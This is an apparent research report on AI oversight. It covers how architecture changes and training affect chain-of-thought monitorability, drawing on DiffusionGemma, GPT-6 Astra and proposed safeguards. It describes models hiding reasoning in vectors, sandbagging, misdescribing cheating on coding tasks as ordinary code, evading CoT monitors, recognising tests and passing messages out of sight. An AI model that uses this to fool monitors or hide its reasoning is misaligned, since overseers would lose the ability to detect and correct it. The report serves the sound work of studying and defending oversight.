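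The agents also relied heavily on human ideas. A language model that classified the components of the 105 best ASI-ARCH designs traced 48.6% to published research, 44.8% to the system's earlier experiments and only 6.6% to original ideas. This makes it more likely that methods built for human designs would work on these, but nobody has tested this. Xu and colleagues measured loss, accuracy, speed and memory, but didn't train a probe or an SAE before and after a redesign. They didn't report opaque serial depth either, although it can be calculated from the architecture alone and they released all 105 designs.

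A design that wins a short search may still never reach a deployed model. Chen and colleagues took six programs from the ten-minute searches and retrained each for an hour. Several stayed ahead of the original for more than 40 minutes, but all six finished behind it, partly because their learning-rate schedules suited only short runs. A new search that drew on ideas from many of the earlier ones produced a better model after an hour, with a BPB of 0.9112 against 0.9295. A company would probably filter its agents' designs in a similar way before training a large model, and each round of filtering would be another chance to check the oversight tools.

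Universities, the Allen Institute for AI and Adobe did most of this work. Frontier companies may set different objectives for agents that work on their own architectures. OpenAI's chief scientist has cited depth to reassure people about GPT-6 Astra, but we can't tell from the finished model's depth whether OpenAI considered depth when it chose the design.

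## How DiffusionGemma's new architecture was tested for transparency

In June 2026 Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma, an open language model with an unusual architecture. That month, Engels and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team, working with the team that built the model, published an audit of how well people could still follow its reasoning. Human engineers designed the architecture, so this was not self-redesign. But they designed it for speed, and it added a channel that passes vectors between steps, where an ordinary model passes only text.

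### How the model fills a canvas

When an ordinary language model serves one person, it spends most of its time loading weights from memory and comparatively little computing with them. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* points out that producing one token takes nearly as long as producing a token for each of 256 users, so much of the processor sits idle. DiffusionGemma uses that idle capacity to work on 256 tokens for the same person. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and improves them over a series of denoising steps:

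1. The transformer reads the prompt and the canvas, and gives every token in its vocabulary of 262,000 a probability at each position. Each position can draw on all the others, including later ones.
2. A sampling rule picks a token for each position, keeps the picks that the model is most certain of, and replaces the rest with new random tokens.
3. The model condenses each position's probabilities into a vector, which it passes to the next step along with the tokens.

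The process stops when the model is confident and its predictions have stopped changing, or after 48 steps. The model then adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts on the next 256 tokens.

The vector for position i is an average of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, weighted by probability:

s_i = Σ_v p_i(v) · e_v,

where p_i(v) is the probability of token v at that position and e_v is its embedding. If the model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the vector is 0.6 · e_cat + 0.4 · e_dog. The token alone would tell the next step only which word the sampler picked, but the vector also tells it how close the choice was. Engineers call this self-conditioning.

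According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the team made the model by fine-tuning a 25.2-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which normally writes one token at a time. DiffusionGemma produces about 1,500 tokens a second on a single chip, compared with 204 for the original, or 303 when a small helper model drafts tokens in advance. It loses some quality in exchange for this speed, scoring 69.1% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 88.3% for Gemma 4. Google's launch announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, recommends the standard model where quality matters most.

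### Two very different depths

Opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation between readable points, depends here on whether the vectors count as readable. If they do, each denoising step is a separate stretch of hidden computation. If they don't, all the steps for a canvas form one long stretch. Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds for both cases:

| Model | Vectors between steps | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
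|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | None | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma | Opaque | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The last row is for the worst case, in which the model runs all 48 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would lower the ratio to roughly 7 to 10.

The figure for Gemma 4 is also too high. A mixture of experts sorts tokens so that each expert can process its share together, then puts them back in order. The program that calculates depth counts this sorting, which improves efficiency but adds nothing to the reasoning. This helps explain why the larger dense Gemma 4 model came out so much shallower. The sort covers the whole context of 256,000 tokens in Gemma 4 but only 256 tokens in a denoising step, so the ratio of 28.6 probably understates the difference. Based on growth rates alone, 48 steps should make DiffusionGemma about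 48 times as deep as Gemma 4.

### Restricting what passes between steps

The formula builds the vectors from token embeddings, which gives some reason to expect that people can read them. But the model has 262,000 tokens to draw on, so it could in principle encode a hidden message in tiny probabilities spread over thousands of unlikely words.

Engels and colleagues tested this by removing any such message. At every step and position, they kept the probabilities of a few likely tokens and spread the rest evenly over the remaining vocabulary. For example, the model might give "nine" 55%, "eight" 30% and "twelve" 5%, and divide the last 10% among thousands of other tokens in a particular pattern. The restriction keeps the three leading probabilities but erases the pattern. If the model had been using the pattern to reason, it should do worse.

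The researchers deleted nearly everything in the vectors except the readable words and checked whether the model could still perform its tasks. This test gives stronger evidence than decoding the vectors would have, because a lens can find readable words in a vector while the model relies on something else in it.

On benchmarks of coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science, DiffusionGemma matched its normal performance when limited to the eight most likely tokens at each position, and also when limited to tokens with a probability above 0.03. At most 33 tokens can pass that threshold at any position, and far fewer do when the model is confident.

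The model could still use a short list of tokens as a code, with "banana" standing for some step in a plan. To check for this, the researchers took 800 real user prompts, ran all 48 steps on each canvas, and compared the tokens that remained after the restriction with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it matched, or was similar in meaning to, a final token no more than ten positions away. Tokens counted as similar if they were among the 50 nearest by embedding.

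With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the tokens were explained even in the earliest steps, mostly as guesses at the final text. The top-eight rule left many more unexplained, especially in late steps, because once the model is nearly certain of one token, the other seven are close to arbitrary. These unexplained tokens may be noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carried hidden reasoning. The two restrictions preserved performance equally well, so only classifying the tokens showed that the threshold was the better basis for calling the vectors readable.

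The matching rule is loose, since a comma or "the" will often match something within ten positions by chance. The unexplained tokens are also not necessarily opaque. The team's own summary, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, suggests that some may be guesses at another way of phrasing the answer.

A follow-up, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, mostly strengthens the result. Engels and colleagues had found that performance fell when they kept too few tokens. The follow-up attributes much of that drop to the sampling rule, which made the restricted model repeat one token in a loop. With a gentler rule and up to 96 steps, keeping only the most likely token was nearly enough to preserve performance.

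The follow-up also found rare cases in which the model computes with its less likely guesses. In one test, the model had to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It was about to answer G and J. When the researchers raised the probability of H for the first letter, but kept G more likely, the second letter changed from J to K one step later. The model had therefore computed the second letter from H, even though H was never the most likely candidate. The final text does not show this computation, but it was not opaque, because both candidates were visible in the probabilities. The same experiment with multiplication instead of addition showed no significant effect.

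### Whether existing monitors still worked

Engels and colleagues started with the 12 public test sets from Guan and colleagues' suite to compare how well a text monitor could read the two models, but they had to drop six. On five of these, at least one of the models hardly reacted to the hint or other change in the prompt, so the monitor had little to detect. The sixth tests whether a model claims to have read a chart it never received, and DiffusionGemma never did this.

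On the six remaining sets, the two models had similar scores on g-mean², which combines how often the monitor catches real cases with how often it clears innocent ones. Three of these sets plant hints in science and mathematics questions, one tests whether the user's opinion sways a moral judgement, and two test whether the text reveals which theorems the model used. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought on every set, which should, if anything, have lowered its scores, because longer chains are generally easier to monitor.

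The test provides little evidence about reasoning inside a single canvas. On seven ordinary benchmarks, DiffusionGemma wrote about 4,000 tokens per answer, which fills about 16 canvases. Each finished canvas is plain text that the model reads before starting the next, much as an ordinary model rereads its own tokens, so long reasoning still had to pass through text many times. A later model with a canvas of several thousand tokens could do all of that reasoning in one canvas, and the researchers list a test of single-canvas reasoning as future work.

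Tools that read activations also survived fairly well. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* applied probes trained on Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma without retraining them. The probes covered 56 concepts, and most of their accuracy carried over, as did most of the effect of steering directions and the accuracy of the Jacobian lens, a relative of the J++ lens. The tools transferred even though the two models' activations became less alike in deeper layers. But this was an easy test for probes, because DiffusionGemma started from Gemma 4's weights and has the same layers and vector widths. The concepts also included clickbait, which is easier to label than sabotage. Engels and colleagues struggled to get useful results from another tool, the logit lens, in the middle layers.

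### Reconstructing how the model reached an answer

Engels and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. A model has variable transparency if people can understand snapshots of its computation, such as the tokens and vectors between two steps. It has algorithmic transparency if people can use those snapshots to reconstruct how it arrived at its output. The restriction test addresses only variable transparency.

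In an ordinary model, a token can depend only on the tokens before it, so later text cannot have influenced earlier text. In DiffusionGemma, any token on the canvas can change at any step in response to any other. The researchers asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer first and explain afterwards. By the fourth step, its leading answer was 9, which is wrong. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8. Someone reading the finished text could not tell that the explanation had corrected the answer.

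Slightly earlier in the same run, the model's predictions were split roughly equally between a one-digit and a two-digit answer. A second digit would push all the following words along by one position, so each word was briefly spread over two neighbouring positions. The researchers call this sequence smearing. In this case the uncertainty was only about spacing, and they found no convincing example of the model mixing two sentences with quite different meanings. If a future model did, an overseer would see two sets of words overlaid and would have to work out which words belonged together.

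A monitor that reads only the finished text can miss a step the model relied on. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes succeeded by writing the 3, using it to calculate the next terms, and then replacing it with "Gold".

The order in which the model accepts tokens is only loosely related to their order in the text. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded when the model first accepted each token in 600 responses. They then measured the correlation between that order and the token's position, which is 1 if the model accepts tokens strictly from left to right and 0 if position makes no difference. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended requests, and about zero for structured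 data. In nearly two-thirds of the responses, the model later withdrew at least one token it had accepted.

This matters for a monitor that assumes the chain of thought leads to the answer. In the follow-up's tests, DiffusionGemma tended to settle its answers to easy problems before finishing the reasoning that appears above them, and scrambling that reasoning changed the answer less often. On harder problems, it usually finished the reasoning first. An ordinary model can also write a justification for a conclusion it has already reached, but it can't insert that justification above an answer it has already written.

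An overseer could recover much of the lost information by saving the intermediate steps, which show what the model changed and when. The overseer would then have more to process, since twelve snapshots of a 256-token canvas contain 3,072 tokens, even with only the model's top guess at each position.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had anticipated the problem three months before the audit. They warned that a text diffusion model might have a low opaque serial depth and still lose the chain of thought as an explanation. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites the audit as showing that readable vectors preserve the model's algorithmic transparency, but the audit team considers DiffusionGemma less algorithmically transparent than a comparable ordinary model.

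### Why the vectors were readable

Engels and colleagues attribute much of their success to the operation that turns probabilities into a weighted average of token embeddings, which pulls whatever passes between steps towards directions that already represent words. It probably also helped that the model inherited its use of language from Gemma 4 and then learned diffusion with less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4 was trained on.

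Diffusion models don't require this readable step. In *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion*, Jo, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built diffusion models that pass on the raw internal vector from just before the model calculates its token probabilities. They chose this vector because it is much smaller than the full list of probabilities. On a number puzzle, a model that passed on the vector reached 56.3% accuracy, compared with 45% for a model that passed on only tokens. This shows that a design without the readable step can be attractive, but not that raw vectors work better than DiffusionGemma's averages. An overseer could still convert the raw vector into token probabilities, but the model's next step would also receive any information the conversion leaves out.

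The readable step also takes time. Sampling takes 3.06 of the 12.63 milliseconds in each of DiffusionGemma's denoising steps, compared with 0.56 milliseconds in a step of Gemma 4, and calculating the weighted averages accounts for a large part of the difference. An agent optimizing only for response time would have a reason to replace that calculation with something faster, and the benchmark scores wouldn't reflect the damage to oversight.

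Engels and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for later models. Larger canvases would allow more reasoning between finished pieces of text. Heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result could teach a model to use its vectors in ways that no longer correspond to words. They want developers to repeat the audit whenever a new architecture moves more of its computation into vectors. The depth calculation and the monitorability tests should need little adaptation. The restriction test will be harder to reuse on a model that feeds back raw vectors, because it edits the token probabilities that DiffusionGemma feeds back.

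## How GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning came to reveal less

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced the same day that its chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Two days earlier, a news report had claimed that Astra had a new architecture that let it do more of its reasoning before writing anything down. Many readers linked the announcement to the reported architecture, but OpenAI had also changed how it trained the model. The effect of that training has to be separated out before the case can count as evidence about architecture.

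### The news report and OpenAI's reply

*The Information*, a technology news site, reported that Astra was a looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, citing a single anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this design is commercially appealing because a developer can get more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model. Such a model also relies less on written notes, so a CoT monitor has less to read.

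Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, responded only with a swear word. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, Kahn (2026) reported experts' warnings that the design could make future AI agents harder to monitor.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops its layers, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to Pachocki's statement. The claim about looping therefore still comes only from the anonymous source.

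A factor of two is modest. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth grows 22% a year, which would double it over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra (1.22^3.5 ≈ 2.0), even without looping. GPT-4 couldn't do much in a single step, so Hashim concludes that Astra probably still has to write down much of its reasoning.

However, OpenAI's monitorability results compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Pachocki compared its depth with GPT-4's. If Sol's depth is also within a factor of two of GPT-4's, Astra could be anywhere from a quarter as deep as Sol to four times as deep. Outsiders also can't convert Pachocki's ratio into a number of steps, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture.

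### What the system card found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. To measure it, OpenAI used Guan and colleagues' suite plus three newer environments. Astra performed each task, and the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

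The monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it read only the chain of thought. It also generally scored lower on Astra when it saw everything, as OpenAI's production monitor does. It scored higher on Astra when it saw only the actions. Part of that gain was real, since Astra's final answers on two sets of questions more often mentioned the hint or opinion that had influenced them. In some other tests, the gain came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

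Astra writes less than the older model, which explains most of the fall. Its chains of thought were shorter, were empty or nearly empty more often, and tended to leave out or soften the evidence a monitor needs. Length alone can lower the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour from long chains and 40% from short ones, whichever model wrote them. If the older model writes long chains 70% of the time, the monitor catches 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%. If the newer one writes them only 30% of the time, the monitor catches 52%. It does as well as before on chains of a given length, but it now misses 48% of misbehaviour overall, up from 32%.

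To check for this, OpenAI compared chains of similar length. The gap largely closed on longer chains in three environments, including one with impossible coding tasks, but remained in two others. In one of those two, researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions. Astra's answers shifted, but the rationale in its chain of thought looked independent of the opinion.

Astra's wording also changed a little, in ways that no measure of depth detects. When it cheated on an impossible coding task, it often described the workaround as ordinary code modularisation, whereas Sol had said more plainly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also tested Astra, found its reasoning compressed but generally understandable, with more unclear phrases. AISI also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning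 became less legible late in long tasks.

Reduced monitorability also makes other safety results less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But a monitor can flag only the misbehaviour it notices. If it noticed 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 60% of Astra's, flags would fall by a quarter even if both models misbehaved equally often. Poorer detection could explain the whole drop only if the monitor caught about half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's. Astra probably does misbehave less than Sol, but the difference may be smaller than the drop in flags suggests.

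### Controlling the chain of thought, and doing without it

Two related measurements changed substantially. The first is chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning. The test pairs benchmark questions with instructions such as "use only lowercase letters in your chain of thought" and counts how often the model complies. Overseers want a low score, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. A model with a high score may still never use this ability against its overseers.

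The other is the no-CoT time horizon, which measures what a model can do when it must answer immediately. Using competition mathematics problems, AISI estimated how many minutes of human work a problem could require before the model's success rate fell to 50%.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
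| Controllability (AISI) | Not given | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon (AISI) | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

Astra's controllability rose over the course of reinforcement learning, reversing an earlier pattern. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that controllability increased with model size but fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most of the models in that study scored below 10%, and reinforcement learning cut the score by more than a factor of ten. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied only 0.3% of the time, but this was on chains of 10,000 characters, which are harder to control than the shorter ones in the table.

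When it released the model, OpenAI was still investigating why. A developer can teach a model to shape its chain of thought by rewarding or penalising what it writes there, but OpenAI is fairly confident that its training applied no significant direct pressure of this kind. It is also "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the difference in controllability. It gave no such assurance about no-CoT capability, even though it found that the two had risen together.

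The time horizon grew by a factor of 8.6 between Sol and Astra. AISI warns that this estimate may be inflated because Astra may have seen some of the problems during training and recalled the answers without reasoning. But OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more than earlier models without a chain of thought, including on tasks that require an immediate number and so leave no room to reason in the answer itself. This result is hard for outsiders to check because OpenAI has no plans to offer users a mode without reasoning.

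These minutes matter to the original case for reading the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues expected that an AI capable of severe harm, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, would rely on planning too elaborate for a single run of the model. Their argument covers fewer plans as models become able to work out more in a single run. But competition mathematics is a narrow sample. A model that can solve a 30-minute algebra problem in one run can't necessarily plan an attack that way, because many decisions in an attack depend on what has happened so far.

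### The causes OpenAI has identified

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on CoT monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself free of supervision.
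- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pre-training makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

None of these is a change in architecture. Two months later, on 10 November, OpenAI researchers, with Pachocki as one of their advisers, published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which examined architecture along with pre-training, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. The models studied ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The researchers used two proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability indicates how far a model needs to write its reasoning down, and CoT controllability indicates how far it could shape what it writes.

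The four causes affected different proxies. Some architectural changes and lower perplexity after pre-training improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

They also acknowledge that the proxies are imperfect. A model that can solve a problem in one run may still write out its reasoning, and Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at getting past a monitor. The proxies are still useful as early warnings, because they can show that a model no longer needs to write out its reasoning while it is still doing so.

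### Why better prediction means less need to write

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(x_i | earlier tokens)),

where p(x_i | earlier tokens) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Pre-training works by pushing this number down.

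Lowering a model's perplexity probably also improves its no-CoT capability, because people often write down a result without showing their working. To predict what follows "The cube of 12 is", a model has to remember or calculate 1,728 without writing any steps. Training rewards it for getting better at this in every subject where people leave out intermediate steps.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that this happens in practice. The lower a base model's perplexity, the more the finished model can do without written reasoning, and changes in architecture can add to the effect. This is a correlation between models that also differ in other ways, but it agrees with what OpenAI found.

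Perplexity also improved at about the right time to explain the change in Astra's written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes figures that OpenAI published in November. Perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, began to improve with GPT-5.3, and was much better by GPT-6.2. OpenAI measured it on a small amount of text, so some of this pattern could be an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

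### How much of the decline comes from architecture

Architecture is least likely to explain the rise in controllability. Controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights but not its layers, so the training must have played a part. A new architecture could still have changed how the model responded to that training, and earlier models did respond differently. OpenAI's assurance counts against this, but outsiders can't test it.

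Capability without a chain of thought is harder to explain because architecture and perplexity aren't separate causes. A developer might adopt looping because it lowers perplexity for a given number of parameters. Part of the improvement that looks like better pre-training would then come from the architecture. To separate the two, OpenAI could train a looped model and an ordinary one to the same perplexity and compare what each can do without written reasoning.

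The depth figure doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody knows how the time horizon grows with depth. If the harder mathematics problems need only a few more steps than the easier ones, a single extra pass through the layers could account for much of the jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes. If they need many more steps, most of the jump must come from something else, such as better use of each layer or memorised answers.

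Some commentators suspected the new architecture because monitorability had fallen further than they expected from general progress. Their suspicion is reasonable, but monitorability would also be expected to fall faster if pre-training suddenly started improving again. On the published evidence, architecture may well have contributed to Astra's shorter chains of thought, but training probably contributed more. Almost all of that evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an obvious stake in the answer.

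If training is the main cause, the problem may be harder to fix. OpenAI could leave recurrent depth out of its next model, but no developer is likely to give up better text prediction.

### The dispute over a small step

Researchers who think the alarm was excessive compare a few loops to a few more layers, which developers have been adding for years. Looping at this scale lets a model do somewhat more computation between tokens but doesn't replace the chain of thought, and Astra's monitorability mostly recovers when it writes at length. Overreacting is also dangerous, because rival companies that wrongly believed OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning might give up on it too. Pachocki warned of such a race, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report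 monitorability.

Hashim describes another view, that no company should sacrifice any monitorability for performance, however little, because doing it once weakens the norm against doing it again. Looping is also easier to extend than an ordinary stack of layers, because extra loops add no weights. Each extra loop still takes time and computation, but a company that already trains and runs looped models would need little new engineering to try more of them.

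Both sides can be right, since one is mainly describing Astra and the other its successors. For the successors, repeated small steps are the greater worry. If depth doubled with each new model, developers could truthfully describe each change as a factor of two, but after five new models the depth would have grown 32-fold. Outsiders might not notice, because they learned about Astra's reported design only from a leak.

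### What OpenAI published about GPT-6.2 Astra

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test, which makes good results harder to trust. Deliberate evasion is a separate problem, but it is harder to detect in a model that needs to write less.

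Another result suggests that even a full chain of thought doesn't always help a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations that GPT-6 Astra had committed in a simulation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. In Guan and colleagues' tests, by contrast, access to the chain of thought had nearly always helped.

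OpenAI did not give the number of cases or an explanation. The chain of thought may have contained an innocent-sounding reason for an action that would have looked suspicious on its own. Models from the same family may also share blind spots, a risk that AISI raised. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI reported that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

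### Human choices and automated ones

People at OpenAI decided how to build Astra, so the case isn't an example of self-redesign, but it shows how cost can push a developer away from written reasoning. Inc. Russia cites an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation, and a company that handles millions of requests would pay for that extra computation on every one.

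OpenAI detected the loss of monitorability with tests it had built, and listed the result among the seven most important things to know about the launch. In 2025 it had already described the concern that changes in training, data or scale could weaken monitorability. The public knew much less about the architecture, which could have remained secret without the leak.

An automated search could cause the same loss without anyone deciding to accept it. Karpathy's autoresearch scores each candidate by bits per byte (BPB), which is perplexity in different units:

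BPB = log₂(perplexity) × (number of tokens / number of bytes).

For example, with a perplexity of 8 and an average of four bytes per token, BPB is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75. For a fixed text and tokenizer, an agent that lowers BPB also lowers perplexity. If lower perplexity reduces a model's need for written reasoning, the correlation ρ in the toy model of selection is negative for CoT monitors, and the search would tend to weaken those monitors even if it never looped a layer. The same argument doesn't apply to probes, because they don't depend on how much a model writes.

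The small models in those searches wrote no chain of thought, so nobody has observed this effect there. But OpenAI already evaluates its largest models on similar work. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model with "High" capability for AI self-improvement. In one of the tests it uses, a model has to find a faster way to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction accuracy.

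## Proposals to make oversight a requirement that every redesign must meet

A company could let an AI system search freely for faster designs and still refuse to use any design that people can't oversee. Researchers have proposed ways to enforce this rule before training, during the search, during training and at release, and ways for outsiders to check that companies follow it. OpenAI already relies on monitorability. A November 2026 paper that Pachocki helped to supervise describes it as a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

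### A ceiling on depth

A developer can calculate a design's opaque serial depth before training it, so the simplest rule is a ceiling on that depth. If the ceiling were twice the depth of the smallest Gemma 3 model (2 × 4,490 = 8,980 steps), a version of that model that runs its layers twice would pass at 8,932 steps, while one that runs them three times would fail at 13,374.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) treats high depth as a reason to test an architecture further rather than ban it. A company would say in advance which architectures might allow much more latent reasoning, and what evidence would show that such a design doesn't make monitoring harder. This is more lenient than a ban toward designs like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has less capacity for hidden reasoning than its high depth suggests.

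Either rule would influence where a search looks for improvements. The best designs in Auto-Research Arena ended up just inside their quality limits, so a search with a depth ceiling would probably produce designs just under it. Agents could also add hidden computation without adding depth, for example by widening the layers. Redwood Research warns that AI agents could communicate out of sight by sharing parts of their attention caches, which would add little depth. It therefore wants companies to report whether their agents exchange vectors or store shared memories as vectors.

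The ceiling should also be a fixed number. If a company allowed each model to be somewhat deeper than the last, the limit would rise with every redesign.

*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes teaching a pre-trained model to stop partway through its layers when the next token is easy to predict, which leaves fewer layers for unwritten reasoning. This could reduce hidden computation on a typical token. It wouldn't lower the model's opaque serial depth if the model could still use every layer on hard tokens, because that depth is measured along the longest path.

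### Monitorability as a penalty or a condition

Many harmful changes leave depth alone, so a search would also need to account for monitorability itself. It could subtract points from designs that are hard to monitor, but then a very fast design could make up for being opaque. Or it could reject every design below a minimum level of monitorability, however fast the design is.

The toy model of selection shows the difference. Suppose first that efficiency E and monitorability M are unrelated (ρ = 0) and that the search again has 1,000 candidates. The table compares a search that ignores M, one that ranks designs by E + 0.37M, and one that rejects designs with M below 0. With a weight of 0.37, the penalty in the second search reduces efficiency as much as the condition in the third.

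| Rule | Expected efficiency of the winner | Expected monitorability of the winner | Chance that the winner is less monitorable than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore monitorability | 3.24 | 0 | 50% |
| Rank by E + 0.37M | 3.04 | 1.12 | 12% |
| Reject if M < 0 | 3.04 | 0.80 | 0% |

The condition rejects half of the 1,000 candidates, but the best of the remaining 500 is only 0.20 standard deviations less efficient than the best of all 1,000. The penalty produces a more monitorable design on average, but about one search in eight still ends with a design that is less monitorable than average. The condition is therefore the better choice for a safety tool that has to work every time.

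The cost rises quickly if efficient designs tend to be harder to monitor:

| Correlation | Expected best efficiency with the condition | Efficiency lost | Share of very efficient designs (E = 3) that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 3.04 | 0.20 | 50% |
| ρ = −0.3 | 2.70 | 0.54 | 17% |
| ρ = −0.6 | 2.12 | 1.12 | 1% |

The condition rejects half of all candidates in every row. With ρ = 0, it rejects them regardless of their efficiency, so many very efficient designs remain. When ρ is negative, most of the rejected designs are efficient ones that the search would otherwise have selected.

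A developer could preserve more efficiency by rejecting a design only when its monitorability falls two standard deviations below the starting point, where a tool breaks. This would sacrifice little efficiency in the first round. But with ρ = −0.3, an unconstrained search loses about one standard deviation of monitorability per round, so the design would reach the limit after about two rounds. Every later design would have to be at least as monitorable as the last, and the efficiency loss would be about 0.54 per round.

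Some evidence suggests that the correlation ρ isn't always negative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make written reasoning more monitorable, even when that isn't a goal of the training. But training with longer contexts sometimes improved performance while reducing the gain in monitorability. The correlation can vary from one design choice to another, so developers would need to measure it for the changes their search makes.

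Measurement error weakens both rules. If the error in M is as large as the real variation between designs, a quarter of the designs that appear to meet the condition fall short of it, even with ρ = 0. The search then picks the fastest design that passed, which may have passed only because of measurement error.

OpenAI ran into a related problem with its own tests. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revisits a training run in which monitorability seemed to fall on a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. The researchers had kept every problem on which a hint seemed to make the model sandbag, but a hint that has no effect will seem to do this about half the time by chance. By late in the run the model was hardly sandbagging at all, so the monitor had little to detect.

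To fix this, they split the samples for each problem. They use 60% to decide whether the hint had a clear effect and the other 40% to score the monitor, so a lucky result in the first group can't inflate the score. If the hint had a clear effect on fewer than 10% of the problems, they report no score, which was the case from about step 600 of the run. A search that relied on the old score might have rejected later versions of the model for no good reason.

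### Training a model to keep its text informative

A model can keep writing out its reasoning after a redesign even if the text no longer has much to do with its answers. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with a reward during reinforcement learning. The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here the quantity is I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought and O is the output. It measures how much reading the chain of thought reduces your uncertainty about the output if you have already read the prompt, and it is zero if the chain of thought adds no information about the output.

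To estimate it, the researchers have the model answer each prompt 16 times. For answer o_i, written after chain of thought z_i, the estimate is

Î_i = log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log [(1/16) · Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k)],

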